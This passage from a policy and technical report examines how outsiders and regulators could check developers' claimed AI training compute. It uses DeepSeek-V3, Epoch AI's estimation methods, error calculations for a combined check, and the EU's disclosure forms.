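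| Reference model | Its score and compute | Compute implied for V3 | Multiple of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 43%, 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45%, 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51%, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 55 |

Even a comparison with DeepSeek's own earlier model makes V3's claimed compute look nine times too low. But the largest figure, 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, is hard to believe. At the speed of the reported run, 2,048 chips would have needed about eight years to do that much computation. All 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have needed four months, leaving none for research, customers or trading.

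Epoch AI's explanation is algorithmic progress. V3 had several design improvements that Llama 3 70B lacked, and its training data may have been better. Patel and colleagues agree, and cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 4-fold or even 10-fold each year. V3 came out about eight months after Llama 3 70B, so these rates would account for a factor of 2.5 to 4.6, well short of the factor of 36 needed to explain the figures in the table.

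The slope explains much of the remaining difference. On the steeper curve that Epoch AI fitted to the GPT models, about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, V3's lead over Llama 3.1 70B implies only about 7 times the claimed compute. Ordinary progress then leaves a factor of about two unexplained, which could easily come from an unusually good team or from the choice of reference model. But a dishonest developer could have given the same explanation, and no one could have refuted it from the scores.

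V3's score also partly reflects reasoning ability that DeepSeek says it distilled from its R1 series during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage can't include training the R1-series teacher, so the reported total leaves out some of the compute that contributed to V3's chat version.

V3 beat every other open model on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, in DeepSeek's tests, but it trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It matched or beat those two models on many mathematics and coding tests. That pattern fits a model with good training methods and a moderate amount of pretraining, but it is weak evidence because recall depends heavily on total parameters, and V3's parameter count was already known.

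If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, outsiders would have had to estimate V3's size from tests. Li's knowledge probes, one such test, underestimated the size of DeepSeek's later V4 Pro by a factor of about nine. An error that large in V3's parameter count would have outweighed every other uncertainty in the compute estimate.

### The distillation allegations

In January 2025 media reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI. OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from training on its models' output, but as Interconnects points out, so much ChatGPT output is now on the web that it is hard to show whether a developer used it deliberately.

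If the distillation allegation were true, DeepSeek's compute figure would be easier to believe, because distillation and hidden chips are competing explanations for the same surprising result. Someone who makes both accusations needs separate evidence for each.

DeepSeek answered the allegation during peer review, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although V3's web data did include text that such models had written. According to the supplement, DeepSeek created the examples for fine-tuning R1 by having R1-Zero generate several solutions to each problem, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having V3 tidy them up. The later, larger set of about 800,000 examples came mostly from an intermediate version of R1.

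In the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that the reply was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough not to need OpenAI's examples. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

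### Replications and later models

The replications Tunstall had in mind test whether RL can produce strong reasoning without a teacher. They provide little evidence about R1's cost and none about V3's pretraining, which accounts for 95% of the GPU-hours.

Later models trained with less compute provide better evidence on V3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which appeared eight months after V3, used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of V3's total. At low reasoning effort it scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond, only slightly below V3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and V3 isn't. But OpenAI had no reason to make DeepSeek's claim look plausible, and its figures show that by mid-2025 a score near V3's did not require 10^25 FLOP or more. An investigator who had flagged V3 in January 2025 could have had this evidence by August, too late for the original dispute.

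## How large a false claim a combined check could detect

Outsiders could check DeepSeek-V3 closely because DeepSeek had released the weights. For a closed model, they have to combine weaker evidence, such as how many facts it can reproduce, how well it scores and how fast it runs. Epoch AI routinely does this for the many models in its database whose developers disclose nothing. It does so to fill gaps rather than expose false claims, but its error rates help show how large a false claim a combined check could detect.

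### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and its number of training tokens, Epoch AI estimates training compute by counting operations. According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers this to working from chips and training time, which usually requires guessing how close the chips came to their peak speed (typically 30–50% in large runs). If the developer publishes neither set of figures, Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence.

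Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, the low and high ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In its 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI gave GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. That is about half the low end of the hardware estimate.

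A model's price and speed give a rough idea of its size. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, but GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second for $30. By modeling what it costs to serve a language model on Nvidia's H200 chips, he estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4. He said this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

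GPT-4o scored 65.4% on Li's knowledge probes, which on Li's line means about 390 billion parameters, roughly twice Erdil's figure. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion, but Erdil puts it at 1.8 trillion, a number OpenAI hasn't confirmed. So Erdil thinks GPT-4 was about nine times the size of GPT-4o, while the probe scores suggest 1.6 times.

Epoch AI estimates the compute of many closed models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI used only reference models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, because less efficient ones would have made the estimates too high.

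To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, which used 6.3 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator who relied on these estimates would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's threshold.

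Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores may relate to compute differently. It judged that o1 was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, given its likely base model and OpenAI's resources. So the 2.2-fold error comes from non-reasoning models, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for reasoning models.

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by how uncertain it is. With 90% confidence, "Confident" entries are within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports.

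### A joint calculation

The calculation below combines two ways of estimating a closed model's pretraining compute. The size route multiplies the parameter count suggested by knowledge probes by guesses for the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. The score-and-token route starts from the model's benchmark scores and corrects for the length of its reasoning.

Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of an estimate, so an interval that extends a factor of three in each direction corresponds to a standard error of log10(3) ÷ 1.645, or 0.29.

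| Quantity | Standard error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.29 | Probes, threefold either way at 90% |
| Active share | 0.20 | 5–20%, centred on 10% |
| Pretraining tokens | 0.15 | 10–30 trillion, centred on 17 trillion |
| Size route | 0.38 | Square root of the sum of the three squares |
| Score-and-token route | 0.50 | Assumption |

The standard error of 0.50 is probably too low. Epoch AI's average error of 2.2-fold corresponds to a standard error of about 0.43 for ordinary models, so 0.50 allows for little additional uncertainty from RL and hidden tokens.

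If the two routes' errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two estimates has a standard error of

1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 0.38² + 1 ÷ 0.50²) ≈ 0.30

The combined check gives the size route 63% of the weight. If a developer understated its compute tenfold, the gap would be one order of magnitude, or about 3.3 times the standard error of 0.30.

The table gives this figure for three sizes of understatement. The number in brackets is the chance of catching the developer if the investigator sets the cut-off so that the check flags 5% of honest developers.

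| True compute ÷ claimed compute | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Size route alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 (95%) | 2.7 (86%) | 2.6 (83%) |
| 4 | 2.0 (63%) | 1.6 (50%) | 1.6 (47%) |
| 2 | 1.0 (26%) | 0.8 (21%) | 0.8 (20%) |

If the errors are independent, the check raises an alarm when the combined estimate exceeds 3.2 times the claim. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 would trigger an alarm only about three times in ten. The Commission's 30% margin for providers' own estimates is far tighter than this factor of 3.2.

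Many alarms would also be false. If one developer in twenty understated its compute fourfold and the rest were honest, about three in five alarms would be for honest developers.

The table also assumes that both routes reflect all of the hidden compute, but a developer with more compute usually trains a larger model on more tokens. If a developer understated its compute tenfold, and had used the hidden compute to train 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens, the size route would mostly reflect the extra parameters. The combined check would then detect the understatement at about 2.3 standard errors, and a fourfold one at 1.4.

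### Errors with a common cause

With a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard error is 0.37, barely below the 0.38 from the size route alone. An investigator who wrongly assumed independence would also falsely flag about 9% of honest developers instead of 5%.

Some correlation is likely because some causes affect both routes. Cleaner training data helps a model store more facts and also raises its benchmark scores, and learning from a stronger model might do the same. In either case, an honest developer's model looks as if it had more pretraining than it did, and the agreement between the two routes makes a false accusation more convincing.

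Meta's 70-billion-parameter models seem to be an example. Li's probes overestimated the size of Llama 3.1 70B by at least 3.5 times, and Epoch AI's method overestimated the compute of its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, by 3.2 times. If the estimates for a closed model had both errors, and the investigator guessed its active share and token count correctly, the combined estimate would be about 3.4 times the true compute, and the check would flag an honest developer.

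Still, a correlation of 0.5 may be too high. Errors in the guessed active share don't affect benchmark scores, and errors in the token count mostly don't either. For the two routes to have an overall correlation of 0.5, the errors of the probes and the score route would need a correlation of about 0.66. Release date mainly affects scores, and a model's readiness to refuse mainly affects the probes, which also lowers the correlation.

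The same problem arises within a single route. Nikolić tests each famous text with fragments of several lengths, and a model that saw one text unusually often will do well on that text at every length. His statistical test therefore treats the results from one text as a block. An investigator who adds more benchmarks to the score route should be as careful, since ten mathematics tests mostly provide the same evidence.

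### What a developer could falsify

A developer that wants to understate its pretraining compute has to make its model look small or make its high scores seem to come from something else. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to distort than others.

Token counts are the easiest to misreport, because the provider does the counting itself. Wang and colleagues point out that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when one company controls the whole process.

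A developer can easily lower a model's factual recall, and so make it look smaller, by having it refuse more questions, though an investigator would see frequent refusals. Raising recall is hard because the developer would have to store more facts in the model or let it look them up. No model exceeds about 28% on the hardest questions, which Li takes as a sign that none currently uses a search tool for them.

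Price and speed are harder to distort in the direction that would help a developer understate its compute. A developer can easily make a small model slow and expensive, but it must spend more on chips or sell at a loss to make a very large one fast and cheap. High speed at a low price is therefore fairly good evidence that a model's active size is modest, though speed measurements are noisy. Epoch AI tested response times in 2026 and suspected that much of the variation came from queueing and routing.

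A developer could make its model underperform on a particular test, but many outsiders test every major model, so hiding a large lead would mean underperforming on all benchmarks. That would reduce sales, because customers pay for general ability. The developer would lose less by admitting the lead and attributing it to RL or better data, an explanation outsiders can rarely disprove.

Li's probes can also test the excuse that a new model is an old one with more post-training and so needed no new pretraining run. When two models both get an obscure question wrong, Li checks whether they give the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never do (the median rate is zero), while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each new version matched the one before on less than 10% of such questions, as if OpenAI had trained a new model each time. Li calls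 such results only suggestive, because some comparisons rest on as few as seven questions, and a model that usually refuses gives few wrong answers to compare. But it is probably harder to change a model's wrong answers about many obscure facts than to change a token count.

Physical evidence is the hardest to falsify because other parties hold some of it. Cloud companies record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But each company sees only its own customers, and developers that own their data centres have no such outside record. Nvidia's H100 counts the operations it performs, but its counters were meant for debugging and don't resist tampering. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

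### What extra disclosure would add

The same calculation gives a rough idea of which disclosures would help most. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the investigator can verify whatever the developer provides.

| What the developer provides | Combined standard error | How far a fourfold lie stands out (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Scores at fixed token budgets | 0.29 | 2.1 |
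| Permission to query the base model | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| The active share | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| The base model's weights | 0.14 | 4.3 |

The table assumes that fixed token budgets remove half of the extra error that reasoning adds to the score route. Querying the base model removes all of it, which leaves the 0.43 of ordinary models. Neither helps much, because most of the error in the score route comes from differences between honest developers' data and methods. Access to the base model would help more if 0.50 is too optimistic. If the true figure were 0.80, a fourfold lie would stand out by only 1.7 standard errors without access and 2.1 with it.

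The weights help far more because the investigator can use them to count total and active parameters directly, as outsiders did for DeepSeek-V3. A developer could then hide compute only by misreporting the number of training tokens. If the true number were ordinary, understating it fourfold would make the claimed number suspiciously low. But a developer that trained on four times the usual number of tokens could report the usual number, and the size route would not detect the understatement. Only the score route or the hardware records could reveal it.

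RL token totals add little to the calculation, because nobody knows how many benchmark points a given amount of RL adds. They do matter for the legal compute total where the law counts RL, as California's does. Without such totals, Epoch AI's estimate of R1's RL compute was 10 to 100 times too high. Consistent reporting would also make the reference models more useful. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, compares the model's training compute with that of other models but leaves out the model's own RL. For one rival it counts only a late stage of training on code, and for another only a trillion tokens of midtraining.

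The EU's AI Office can already request some of this information. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice has entries for total parameters, the amount of training data, hardware-days, energy use and training compute. It has no entries for active parameters, RL tokens, a base checkpoint or scores at fixed budgets. But a regulator can work out the active share of parameters from another entry, the computation needed for a stated inference task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If that task took 2 × 10^16 FLOP, the usual rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token would give 100 billion active parameters, which the regulator could divide by the total.

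The hardware-days could be the most useful entry if the regulator can verify them. Even if a run could have achieved anywhere from 20% to 60% of peak speed, a wider range than Epoch AI's typical 30–50%, chip-hours would give compute with a standard error of about 0.15 orders of magnitude. A claim that was wrong by a factor of two would then differ from the estimate by about two standard errors, and no combination of outside tests is nearly that sensitive. But a company could attribute some of the hours to experiments, which normally use far more compute than the final run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators keep a register of the work their chips do, and that a data centre trusted by both sides rerun part of a declared workload to confirm that it happened.
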